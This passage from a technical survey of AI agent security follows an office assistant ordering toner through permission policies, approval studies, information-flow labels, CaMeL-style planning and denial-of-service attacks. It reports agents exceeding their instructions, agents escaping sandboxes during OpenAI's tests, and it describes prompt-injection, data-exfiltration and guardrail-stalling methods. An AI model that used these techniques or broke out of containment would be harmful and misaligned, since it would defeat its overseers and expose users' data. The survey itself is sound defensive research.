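| Orders | Known suppliers, up to €500 an order and €1,000 a month | New suppliers, or orders above either limit | Delivery to any address but the firm's |
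| Notes | Prices and product preferences | Anything about payments | – |
| Payroll, supplier records, this policy | – | – | Everything |

The monthly limit is there because a hijacked assistant could otherwise place one €480 order after another. The host enforces it as follows:

1. The model emits a call that names a supplier, a product and a quantity.
2. The host looks up the supplier in the firm's records and gets the price, including delivery, from the supplier's ordering system. It ignores any total that the model states.
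3. It adds the price to the month's spending and compares both figures with the limits.
4. It refuses the order, holds it for approval, or reserves the money and then places it. Reserving first prevents two simultaneous orders from spending the same remaining budget.

The assistant must have no other way to buy things, such as a browser with a saved payment card. Otherwise it could bypass the check even without an attacker, since agents often choose a more powerful tool than the task requires, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026).

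The control in the last row of the table protects the policy itself. Sourcegraph's coding agent, Amp, could edit its own settings file. An attacker could inject an instruction that made Amp add malicious commands to the list of commands it ran automatically. The policy should therefore be stored where the agent cannot edit it.

Refusals will also happen in ordinary use. In *AC4A* (2026), an access control system for agents, an agent that is refused can ask the user for the missing permission or skip the step. The most secure arrangement is for the user to write the permissions by hand and for the agent to either ask or skip when it reaches a limit.

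### Why the right policy is hard to write

This policy would still allow the attack in which a supplier turned an order for two boxes into six, if the firm already bought from that supplier, because the €480 total is within both limits. A rule that allowed only two boxes would stop the attack, but the right quantity changes from one request to the next. This makes least privilege hard to apply to open-ended tasks.

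The right permissions can also change during a task. The manager may add paper to the order, or a supplier's page may include an instruction for new customers to register first, which the assistant may have a good reason to follow. Web browsers face a similar problem when a page loads new code, but they can restrict the code according to the address it came from, whereas an agent usually has no reliable record of where an instruction came from. The safe rule is that a web page can give the assistant a reason to ask for more permission but can never grant it.

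*Sapien* (2026) describes a way to write rules for a single task. A Sapien policy specifies permitted sequences of tool calls and can carry values from one call to a later one. For the toner request, the policy could allow any number of searches followed by one order, for two boxes, at the price that the supplier's site returned. It can also contain gaps that the system fills with generated rules during the task. This makes the policy more flexible, but the generated rules may be wrong.

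Policies are also hard to enforce because people think of them in terms of meaning, while the enforcing software handles commands and files. A manager may want the assistant to share nothing confidential. The operating system can detect that a program has opened a file and then a network connection, but not whether the file is confidential. The table above has the same weakness. The host can recognise a bank account number in the notes by its format, but it may miss a sentence that recommends paying a particular supplier early.

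*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes to close this gap by limiting the operations agents can request. Before it starts, an agent must declare its inputs, outputs, tools, network addresses, budget and the points at which a person must confirm an action. It then receives only the operations it declared, such as "send this message", and never a raw network connection. These operations are easier to check than mouse clicks because, for example, a call to place an order has a field for the amount and a click does not. But AgenticOS is a design without test results, and someone still has to check that each declaration fits the task before approving it.

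A second model could check whether each tool call fits the manager's request. This monitor can take meaning into account, but it is probabilistic, so there is no exact specification of what it will block. Attackers can also search for inputs that fool it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results for such a judge. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier and keeps out most hostile text. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

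In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's shared history. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) suggests a partial remedy, which is to tell the checker exactly what the user has authorised the agent to change.

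### Turning ordinary language into rules

A compromise is to have a model write the policy and ordinary code enforce it. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts structured rules that compile into a deterministic checker of tool calls. The same call in the same circumstances then always gets the same answer, and a person can read the rules before they take effect. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) instead turns policy documents into prompts for a small model, which judges the agent's inputs and outputs as it works. This suits vague rules, but the monitor is still probabilistic. Sapien combines the two approaches, using exact checks where it can and a model for conditions that only ordinary language can express.

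Deterministic enforcement is no help if the translation is wrong. Let *N* be the policy in ordinary language and *P* the formal version. A correct translation would satisfy

*P* allows action *a* in state *s* if and only if *N* allows *a* in *s*

for every action and every state the system can reach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that nobody can check this directly, because *N* is ambiguous. "Find a cheaper source of toner and order two boxes" does not specify whether "cheaper" means per box or per printed page, or whether it includes delivery. An automated check of whether *N* and *P* agree has to interpret *N*, so it is probabilistic too.

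Three research problems remain. Someone has to define the terms a policy uses, such as which sites count as trusted. Policies may need a restricted form that makes the check reliable. Translators need a known bound on how far their rules can depart from the original. Attackers make these problems harder because, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns, a manipulated request can produce a broader permission than the user intended.

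Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured one small part of the translation. A language model read each tool's name, description and input format and decided whether the tool could take actions such as spending money, deleting things or sending messages. Yan then simulated rules that banned each kind of action. The rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. Referring uncertain cases to a person reduced the first figure to 11% but raised the second to 7%.

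The test included many deliberately difficult tools, so the error rate on a typical set might be lower. But it included no deliberately deceptive descriptions, which a malicious supplier might write. A firm whose assistant has six tools should classify them by hand.

Explicit rules are safer to tighten than a model judge's instructions. If the firm lowers its limit from €500 to €300 and changes nothing else, the host will still refuse every order it would have refused before. Rewording a model's instructions to make it stricter doesn't guarantee this.

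### Human approval

Some decisions, such as whether to buy from a supplier the firm doesn't know, are too unusual or too dependent on context for a rule to cover. The obvious solution is to ask a person. This works best if the person pays attention, understands the request and has the facts to judge it.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they handle an agent's requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved them by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. More than three-quarters paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These figures are self-reported, so practitioners may be less careful than they suggest.

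Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this rate alone does not prove carelessness, and the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

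The testers caught six commands that the classifier missed. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have caught 89.6%, hardly more than the classifier alone. The testers' performance also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic used this experiment to justify a change to its own product. Some real users may do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and so had little to lose. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. But even if careful reviewers did several times better than these testers, they would miss many dangerous commands.

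In Yan's main experiment, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Each request described the action in plain language, including any amount of money.

| Who decides | Excess actions blocked | Requests per person |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the person | 53.9% | 10.0 |
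| The person sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 |

In the second arrangement, the model referred all seven excess actions to the person, so none went ahead without the person's approval. The rules decided few actions in advance, because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask". They then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. In the group that had to approve each action individually, 32% accepted a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested, compared with 61% of those who had set their rule to "ask".

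These figures don't measure harm. One of the excess actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group were happy to allow. Yan also recruited some of the rule-setting participants later than the rest and did not assign them randomly. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people who write their own rules will be better protected.

Many approval requests also lack the information needed to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, for example because it named a script without saying what the script would do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the relevant facts may lie outside the action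 itself. A request to pay a toner supplier €180 looks routine unless it also shows that the account number came from a web page yesterday and does not match the firm's records.

People seem to give more attention to questions worth answering. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections must concern quality rather than safety, but they show that people are reading the plans. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and contrasts a system that asks five times a day with one that asks 500 times. Its results come from modelling rather than from observing reviewers, but they fit the decline in Anthropic's experiment.

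For the office assistant, the host should use simple rules wherever they are sufficient and request a person's approval only in rare cases, such as new suppliers and large orders. The request should show the supplier, the amount, the account and anything unusual about them. The approval should apply only to that exact order. Otherwise, the action that runs may differ from the one the person approved.

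### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through a shared service for installing software. They also used this service to exchange messages between tests that should have been isolated from one another.

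One reading is that containment fails against sufficiently capable agents. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents got past it using previously unknown flaws in the shared service. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that a model built for cybersecurity work escaped from an ordinary virtual machine three times in an August test. Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) endorses the Trail of Bits conclusion that off-the-shelf virtual machines are not enough for such agents.

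*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes the other view, that OpenAI applied containment incompletely. OpenAI blocked direct connections, but the agents could reach a service that could make outside requests for them. The service also gave them a shared place to write and broader network access than they needed to install software. OpenAI had also not switched on its usual monitoring for these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, though it improved that monitor using what it learned from the incident.

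The incident fits the second reading better, because the restrictions had an obvious gap. But closing that gap would not have guaranteed containment, because any service the agent can reach, and the virtual machine it runs in, may have unknown flaws. The best protection is to put fewer and simpler components within the agent's reach. This is hard for a laboratory that wants to test hacking skills, but much easier for a firm whose assistant needs only a few narrow tools and never has to run code.

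## Exfiltration and tracking data from input to output

The sample policy for the office assistant lets it read the firm's mailbox and public web pages without asking anyone. Both permissions are reasonable, and the assistant needs both to compare toner prices with earlier quotes. Together they are enough for a leak:

1. The assistant reads an email in which one supplier quotes a confidential price.
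2. It reads a page on a rival supplier's website. A planted instruction there asks for the lowest competing quote as part of the address of a further page.
3. If the model follows the instruction, the host requests that address, and the rival finds the quote in its server's records.

The policy allows each of these steps. The leak needs access to private data, text that an attacker can write, and a way to send something out. Removing any one of them would stop the leak, but the toner task uses all three. A sandbox or an approval rule that checks one action at a time will not detect the combination.

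*Flowsh* treats all web requests as output because a server sees the address of every request. It cites OpenAI agents that were only permitted to read the web but wrote to a public wiki and communicated with other agents.

### Two leaks and the missing checks

ChatGPT's Mac app leaked users' conversations in the addresses of invisible images until OpenAI released a fix, even though OpenAI already had a defence against this kind of attack. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, the discoverer's account, the defence was a service that checked for OpenAI's apps whether a link or image was safe to display.

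The app did not check whether a new memory came from the user or from a stranger's document. It also did not prevent text from the user's conversations from being sent out in an image URL.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An instruction hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys from a settings file. The agent then passed the keys to a network command, which sent them out in a domain name lookup. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown servers, but this one was on its list of permitted commands. It did not check whether the text given to the command came from a secret file. Removing the command from the list would close this route, but adding that check would also cover other permitted commands that can reach the network.

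### Labels, propagation and the rule at the exit

Information flow control, an idea from the 1970s, makes this kind of check systematic. The system labels data when it arrives, carries the labels along as programs use the data, and checks them before anything leaves.

A small example needs only two labels, "secret" for data that outsiders may not read and "untrusted" for data that an outsider could have written. Anything computed from several inputs gets all of their labels. If *z* is computed from *x* and *y*, then ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ∪ ℓ(*y*), where ℓ(*x*) is the set of labels on *x*.

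Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use two exit rules that suit the office assistant:

- It may take a consequential action, such as placing an order, only if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision.
- It may send data out if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision, or if every recipient is allowed to read the data.

The table applies these rules as the assistant reads more.

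| The assistant has read | Labels | Fetch another web page? | Place an order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | None | Yes | Yes |
| Also the firm's own price records | Secret | Yes | Yes |
| Also a supplier's web page | Secret, untrusted | No | No |

After the third step, the assistant cannot request the address that would leak a quote. It also cannot order toner unless a person approves. An email from a supplier would carry both labels from the start, so reading one would immediately impose the same restrictions.

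In the second row, the assistant is allowed to send secrets out because no attacker could have influenced it. This rule protects against attacks but not against the model's own mistakes. *Flowsh* can remove this permission, but doing so leads to more approval requests.

A label can also list who may read something. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

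Strict rules need two kinds of controlled exception. Declassification removes a secrecy label, for example when the manager decides that a supplier may know the firm's budget. Endorsement removes the untrusted label, for example when the manager reads a supplier's terms and accepts them as a basis for action.

Endorsement can save the user many approvals. In Kolluri and colleagues' example, a harmless email contains ten tasks that each need a trusted context, and the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. They deliberately left out declassification because whether it is right to release private information depends heavily on the situation, which users can better take into account by approving each disclosure.

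An endorsement is safer if the data can take only a few values. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes an agent that sorts an untrusted email into one of *n* fixed categories and endorses the result. An attacker can influence the choice of category, which conveys at most log₂ *n* bits, but cannot insert new text.

### Why everything ends up with every label

In an ordinary program, we can trace which inputs went into which result, but nobody can yet reliably tell which parts of a language model's context influenced a given output. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so the output must carry every input's labels. After a few steps, all new data is labeled both secret and untrusted, so the labels no longer help tell data apart. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that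 it can make agents unusable without safe, automatic rules for removing labels.

*Flowsh* ran an agent on 17 office tasks, three times each, with nobody available to approve anything. The agent completed all 24 runs that did not combine private with untrusted data, but only 6 of the 27 that did. With a simulated approver that always decided correctly, the agent completed 21 of those 27.

A firm can use this pattern without label-tracking software. It can run one session that searches the web and knows only which toner to look for, and another that reads private records and cannot reach the web. The manager then compares the two results. This is less convenient, but a supplier's page cannot make the web session leak a quote from the private records, because that session has never seen them.

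Researchers hope to measure how much each input actually influences an output, for example by removing the input and checking whether the agent's actions change. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this as an open research direction.

### How CaMeL keeps the planner clean

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps untrusted data away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts, which would handle the toner request like this:

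1. A planning model reads the manager's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program searches for toner, extracts a price from each page, picks the cheapest supplier and orders two boxes.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores each result in a variable that the planning model does not see.
3. When the program needs a price from a page of text, the interpreter passes the page to a second, quarantined model. That model has no tools and can only return a value.
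4. The interpreter records where every value came from and who may read it. Values computed from others inherit these labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their labels and allows or refuses the call.

This avoids most of the label explosion, because the planner's context stays trusted and the labels belong to separate variables. It also stops the attack that turned an order for two boxes into six, because the quantity is in the program before the assistant opens any web page. An instruction on a page can change only the values that the program takes from that page.

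### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel software, and planted instructions meant to divert the agent. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in the original tests with "comparable task performance". Later tests confirm the security but show a larger drop in task performance.

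*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reran CaMeL on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The test required changes to CaMeL's published code, which may have affected CaMeL's score.

Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, it completed 66.7% of runs with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. The toner request shows why the checks reduce completion. A cautious policy would block payment to a supplier whose name came from a web page, but the purpose of the task is to find a new supplier on the web.

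Fixing the plan in advance can itself reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks with the policies turned off. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models may write plans that cover more of what could happen.

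*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as GPT-4o with no defence on the median AgentDojo task.

### Successors that recover some of the loss

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which also hides untrusted results in variables, but its planner chooses one step at a time. The planner can open a variable and read it, but its whole context then becomes untrusted and the exit rules restrict what it can do. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES. Prudentia gives the planner information about the labels and rules, so that it can avoid opening variables unnecessarily or ask the user for an endorsement.

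The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that each design completed without any human help, using o3-mini, an older OpenAI model.

| Design | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| A person must approve every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Labels on the agent's whole context | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

An agent with no protection completes more tasks than one with labels, but a careful firm would make it ask before every consequential action. By these figures, labels let the agent do more by itself than it could under that arrangement. *Flowsh* similarly reduced approvals per completed task from 6.7 to 1.2 on its office tasks, while the completion rate fell from 96.1% to 88.2%. Those results assume a perfect approver, but the people in Anthropic's experiment were far from perfect.

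Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, completed 75% of the banking runs with GPT-5.2 while always enforcing its labels. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Randori's planner can write endorsements into the program before it reads any outside data. When Garby and colleagues removed this ability, the completion rate with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75% to 62.5%.

The security figure covers 144 combinations of task and attack, but only 47 of them test the tracking. In the other 97, the attack required a tool call or file that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so fixing the plan in advance generally defeats it without any labels. Both successful attacks were among the 47.

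*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) drops CaMeL's rule that a model that has read untrusted data may not use tools. Instead, a helper model can keep using them within the limits set by its labels. Garby and colleagues report that this design completed 8 of 21 messaging tasks with its policies on and 15 with them off, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. The extra flexibility therefore helped little on these tasks.

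Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL to agents that give work to one another. They found that protection can fail in this setting even if each agent runs CaMeL, because the first agent may copy text from a supplier's page into its request and the second treats the whole request as trusted. Their version sends instructions and data through separate channels. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the new version. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so the attacks were not very strong. The better evidence for the new version is that it blocks the route used by all the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL on each agent.

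*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a screen. The planner has to anticipate pop-ups, failed clicks and unfamiliar layouts without seeing any of them. Its programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, which is probably too little for most office work.

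### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

If the manager asks the assistant to "do what the landlord's email says", a program written before the email is read cannot contain the right steps. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the failures on ordinary tasks to this kind of problem, where the need for another action became clear only after a tool returned its result.

A planner can get around the restriction, but doing so may bring back the original danger. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. In Garby and colleagues' tests, CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named, so an attacker who controlled the file could control the agent when the policy checks were off.

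In both successful attacks on Randori, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a text file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can block or allow all payments based on the file, but they cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a false one. Garby and colleagues note that several independent systems have had trouble with the same case, and regard it as a limit of the whole approach.

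### False values in a correct plan

Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a plan that reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address, and sends Bob a message. The plan is correct, but if someone has posted a false address in the channel, the message goes to the wrong person. Their system can detect this risk before the plan runs by converting the plan into a model of all its possible paths and checking rules such as "never send a message to an untrusted address". If a path breaks a rule, the planner gets a description of that path and tries to repair the plan.

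This works only if there is a trusted source for the address. The natural source for a price is the supplier, who may lie. Comparing the price on the page with the one in the ordering system would show whether they differ.

False values can also determine which part of a program runs, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it because its plan included a step for closing such notices. Every action was in the plan, but the click led to the attacker's website. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) also finds that trusted planning does not prevent branch steering, and tests permissions that expire when the program moves to another branch.

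### Slow leaks

A secret can also leak one bit at a time without appearing in any message. Garby and colleagues found two ways this could happen in CaMeL. The interpreter updates a variable's label when the program assigns the variable a value. If a secret causes the program to skip an assignment, the variable keeps its old value and its public label, even though that value now reveals something about the secret.

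The other leak comes from retries. When a program fails, software outside the interpreter can start another attempt, and this software does not track labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt may depend on a secret, so each retry can reveal one yes-or-no fact about it. Twenty such facts are enough to identify a bank balance of up to €1 million to the nearest euro. These leaks are gaps in the guarantee more than easy attacks, because an attacker would still need a program that tests the right conditions, and CaMeL's planner does not read the attacker's text.

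Garby and colleagues closed both gaps in their system and used a proof checker to verify that secrets cannot influence its public results, except by affecting whether a run finishes. The guarantee does not cover how long a run takes, so someone who can time the agent's requests may still learn something about the secrets.

The assistant's choice of action can also reveal secret data. Suppose it visits one supplier's site if the firm's budget is above €200 and another's if it is below. The second supplier could learn something about the budget from the visit, even if the request contains no secret text. To prevent this, the system would have to label both the data and the decision as secret, and the assistant would then need permission to visit either site.

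## Availability: making an agent stop, stall or refuse

Denial of service against an agent means preventing it from finishing legitimate work in time for the result to be useful. Nothing has to crash. If the office assistant spends a whole afternoon on one web page and misses a supplier's deadline, the attack has worked. It can take four forms:

| Form | What happens | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
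| Flooding the service | Requests take up more capacity than the model's servers have | Access to the service |
| Exhausting the host | Files or stored text fill the host's disk or memory | A way to make the agent download or store things |
| Trapping the agent | The agent repeats steps, or takes irrelevant ones, until it reaches a limit | Text that the agent reads |
| Turning the safety filter against the agent | The filter takes too long or rejects harmless actions | Text that the filter reads |

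Other attacks let the task succeed but raise the bill. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persistent Billable State* that these attacks also interrupt the work once they use up a session's budget.

### Why one document can replace a flood

An ordinary web server does a small, fairly predictable amount of work for most requests, so an attacker usually needs to send many requests to overload it. A language model's work depends heavily on how much it writes. It reads its input in one pass, but needs another pass for every token it generates, and it occupies memory until it finishes. Generating 4,000 tokens for one request takes roughly as much work as generating 100 tokens for each of forty requests. In an agent, a single document can also stay in the context and slow down every later step.

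In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for short prompts that make a model write very long replies. Their program submits a prompt, measures the length of the reply, adjusts the prompt and tries again, so it needs only the access that any customer has. For four of the eight models tested, the search used about 10,000 tokens to find a prompt that produced a reply of over 4,000 tokens, and for the others it used up to 100,000. The search cost about $0.02 for DeepSeek R1 and $0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

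They then sent ten such prompts a minute to their own server, which had four consumer graphics cards. Each prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes, so around forty were soon running at once. After 80 prompts the server ran out of memory and many requests failed. Li and colleagues report that throughput can fall to 1% of normal.

All the load tests ran on private or university machines, which have far less capacity than a large provider's, because overloading a commercial service would have harmed its customers. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) think providers isolate customers well enough that such attacks are unlikely to affect other people's agents much. The prompts also transferred poorly, mostly producing fewer than 800 tokens on models unrelated to the one they were written for.

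Li and colleagues tested three defences. Capping replies at 128 tokens kept the small server stable, but that is too short for much legitimate work, and a cap of 1,024 hardly helped. Software that looked for repeated phrases delayed the attack's effect by only a few dozen prompts and slowed the service even before that. The best defence was fair scheduling, in which each request generates up to 1,024 tokens and then rejoins the queue. This stopped a single attacker from monopolising the server, but it delayed long legitimate answers, and several attackers together could still clog the queue.

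### Exhausting the host

An agent can fail even if its model provider has plenty of capacity, because the host stores downloads, tool results and conversation history on its own machine. Luo and colleagues built a tool called AgentDoS to find places where this storage can grow without limit. It uses fuzzing, a method that feeds a program many generated inputs until one makes it fail:

1. The tool scans the agent's source code for operations that store data in memory or on disk.
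2. It works out when the agent releases the data: after one reply, at the end of the session, or never.
3. A language model writes ordinary-sounding requests meant to trigger each operation, such as a request to download and summarise a file.
4. The tool measures how much memory or disk space each request uses, and rewrites the most promising ones until the agent stops responding.

Step 2 determines the attack. If the agent frees memory after each reply, a single request has to exhaust it, for example by loading the same large file repeatedly. If the agent never deletes its files, many small requests can fill the disk. One agent stopped each download after 30 seconds, which limited files to about 300 MB, but it never deleted them. About 34 such downloads would fill the 10 GB disk that Luo and colleagues gave agents with no stated minimum requirement.

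AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents, and 15 of the flaws were listed in the public register of vulnerabilities by the time of publication. Luo and colleagues report a detection rate of 94.7%, which is probably too high because they measured it against a list consisting almost entirely of flaws the tool itself had found. They also checked by hand a random 5% of the operations the tool had not flagged, and two of those 103 were exploitable. If that sample is representative, the tool missed about 40 exploitable operations.

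Developers have responded with ordinary fixes. AutoGPT, one of the affected agents, now limits each download to 100 MB and each run's folder to 1 GB, and deletes the folder when the task ends. Other developers added timeouts, quotas and stricter input checks. A dozen simultaneous runs could still fill a small disk, so a host also needs a limit on total storage across runs. Limits that are too low can stop legitimate work, since an agent that reviews scientific literature may need to download hundreds of papers.

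The user whose request triggers a failure may not be responsible for it. An attacker can fill the disk almost to its limit and leave, so that the next user's normal request makes the agent fail. Logs should therefore record who used the space as well as whose request failed.

### Trapping the agent in useless steps

In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) tried to make agents malfunction without asking for anything obviously harmful. They told agents either to keep repeating their last action or to do something harmless but irrelevant. They ran 144 test cases covering more than 300 tools, with a language model simulating the tools' responses. Agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 15.3% of tasks without an attack, 59.4% with the repetition attack and 26.4% with the irrelevant action. The repetition attack raised the failure rate from 9.1% to 32.1% for GPT-4 and from 10.5% to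 88.1% for Claude 2.

Those figures overstate the danger from strangers, because the researchers put the attack in the user's own request. The longer 2024 version of *Breaking Agents* also tested attacks hidden in material the agent reads. Against a working email agent, the repetition attack succeeded 90% of the time when placed in the user's request but only 20% when placed in an incoming email. For the attack that triggers an irrelevant action, the rates were 75% and 60%. Neither attack worked when hidden in a file given to an agent that analyses spreadsheets. The models tested are all several generations old now, and newer ones resist planted instructions much better.

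Asking a model to spot these attacks worked badly. When Zhang and colleagues asked whether an instruction was harmful or against policy, the model flagged none of them, though it caught most instructions to steal data or cause direct harm. When asked about deliberate malfunctions, it caught 20% of the repetition attacks and none of the irrelevant actions. A counter in the host seems more promising for repetition, because it can stop the third identical tool call without having to judge intent.

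Blocking can also spread between agents. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CORBA*, designed a message that leads an agent to keep repeating it and to pass it on to its neighbours. They tested it in groups of agents built with the open-source frameworks AutoGen and Camel, and compared it with a simpler attack like the one in *Breaking Agents*. The table gives the average share of agents blocked in groups of ten.

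| Model | AutoGen, CORBA | AutoGen, simpler attack | Camel, CORBA | Camel, simpler attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 52% | 92% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 41% | 76% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 44% | 54% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30% | 31% | 36% | 39% |

CORBA's advantage was clearer when the groups had a more complex layout. In a star, where one central agent connects all the others, CORBA blocked 92% to 98% of agents, compared with 72% to 82% for the simpler attack. In randomly connected groups, it blocked 67% to 75%, compared with 32% to 57%. Blocking peaked after about four to eight turns. But these agents could talk freely and had no fixed job. Such a message would have little chance to spread if the host let agents exchange only order numbers and prices.

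### Turning the safety filter against the agent

Many hosts use a second model, called a guardrail, to review each action before they carry it out. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that text in a document can make a guardrail reason at much greater length than usual. The text imitates a safety assessment, so the guardrail treats it as part of its task.

They developed the text on one open guardrail and tested it on eight models, including that one. It lengthened the guardrails' reasoning to between 13 and 63 times normal. Six earlier attacks on language models lengthened the reasoning by at most 20%, probably because most rely on unrelated puzzles or odd strings of text, which a guardrail only inspects. One of the six, *Crabs* (2025), had increased delays at model services more than 250-fold.

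In a test with several agents sharing one guardrail, the worst single check took over 12 minutes, 148 times longer than normal. The average slowdown was between 1.6 and 10.3 times, depending on where the researchers put the attack text. One poisoned agent still made the others wait about two minutes and cut the group's throughput by 23%. An attack can therefore stall a group without spreading from one agent to another.

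In the test on coding agents, checking time for one task also reportedly rose from 138 seconds to 59 minutes. This figure appears to be calculated rather than measured, because it matches 15 actions at 9.2 seconds each, multiplied by the average growth in reasoning of 25.9 times. The paper describes 20 tasks, but its results table shows only three for each hiding place.

The same test showed that an attacker can also cause false alarms. The guardrail rated no action as high-risk without an attack, but when the text was in a project's files, it rated some legitimate actions as medium or high risk, which would have blocked them.

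Zhou, Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable guardrails are more vulnerable because they follow the planted structure more faithfully. In their own web test, however, the text slowed the weaker GPT-4o mini by a factor of 27.6 and DeepSeek-R1 by only 6.9. The length of the guardrail's normal answer may matter more than its capability. One guardrail for desktop agents had learned to give a short verdict, and planted text alone did not make it produce a long answer. The researchers had to force it to keep generating, which an attacker who can only plant text could not do.

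As precautions, a guardrail can give its verdict in a few tokens, and the host can keep third-party text away from it, as Anthropic does by withholding tool results from its auto mode classifier.

### What a halt leaves behind

If a chatbot stops halfway through an answer, the user can ask again. Stopping the office assistant is riskier, because it may already have acted. Suppose it sends an order for toner and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The supplier may never have received the order, may have rejected it, or may already be filling it. If the assistant assumes the order failed and sends it again, the firm may pay twice, but if it assumes the order succeeded, the firm may run out of toner.

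A timeout limits how long the host waits, but it does not show what happened. The host can safely repeat a web search after a timeout, but it needs a way to prevent duplicates before it repeats an order.

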